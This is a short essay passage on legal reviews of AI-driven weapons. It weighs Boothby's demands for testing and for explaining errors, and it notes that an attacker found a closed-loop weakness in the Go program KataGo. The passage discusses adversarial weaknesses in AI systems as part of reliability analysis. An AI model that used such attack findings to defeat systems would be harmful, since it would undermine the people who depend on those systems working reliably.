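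Boothby acknowledges that human soldiers also make mistakes. He suggests that people can identify and learn from a human error, while the cause of an AI system's error may stay hidden. The experiments with stockings and swapped photographs give some reason to doubt his claim about human error, because people often misreport why they chose as they did.

Boothby's requirements for testing are hard to meet. A weapons reviewer considers only the circumstances in which a state intends to use a weapon, so the tests have to reproduce the data and tasks the system will meet in those circumstances. Boothby adds that testers need a complete list of whatever could make the system go wrong, from bias to enemy hacking. Nobody could have included closed loops in such a list for KataGo before an attacker discovered that weakness.

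Partial knowledge of how a model works can make more of its behavior predictable, such as how "@@" disrupts Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaks.
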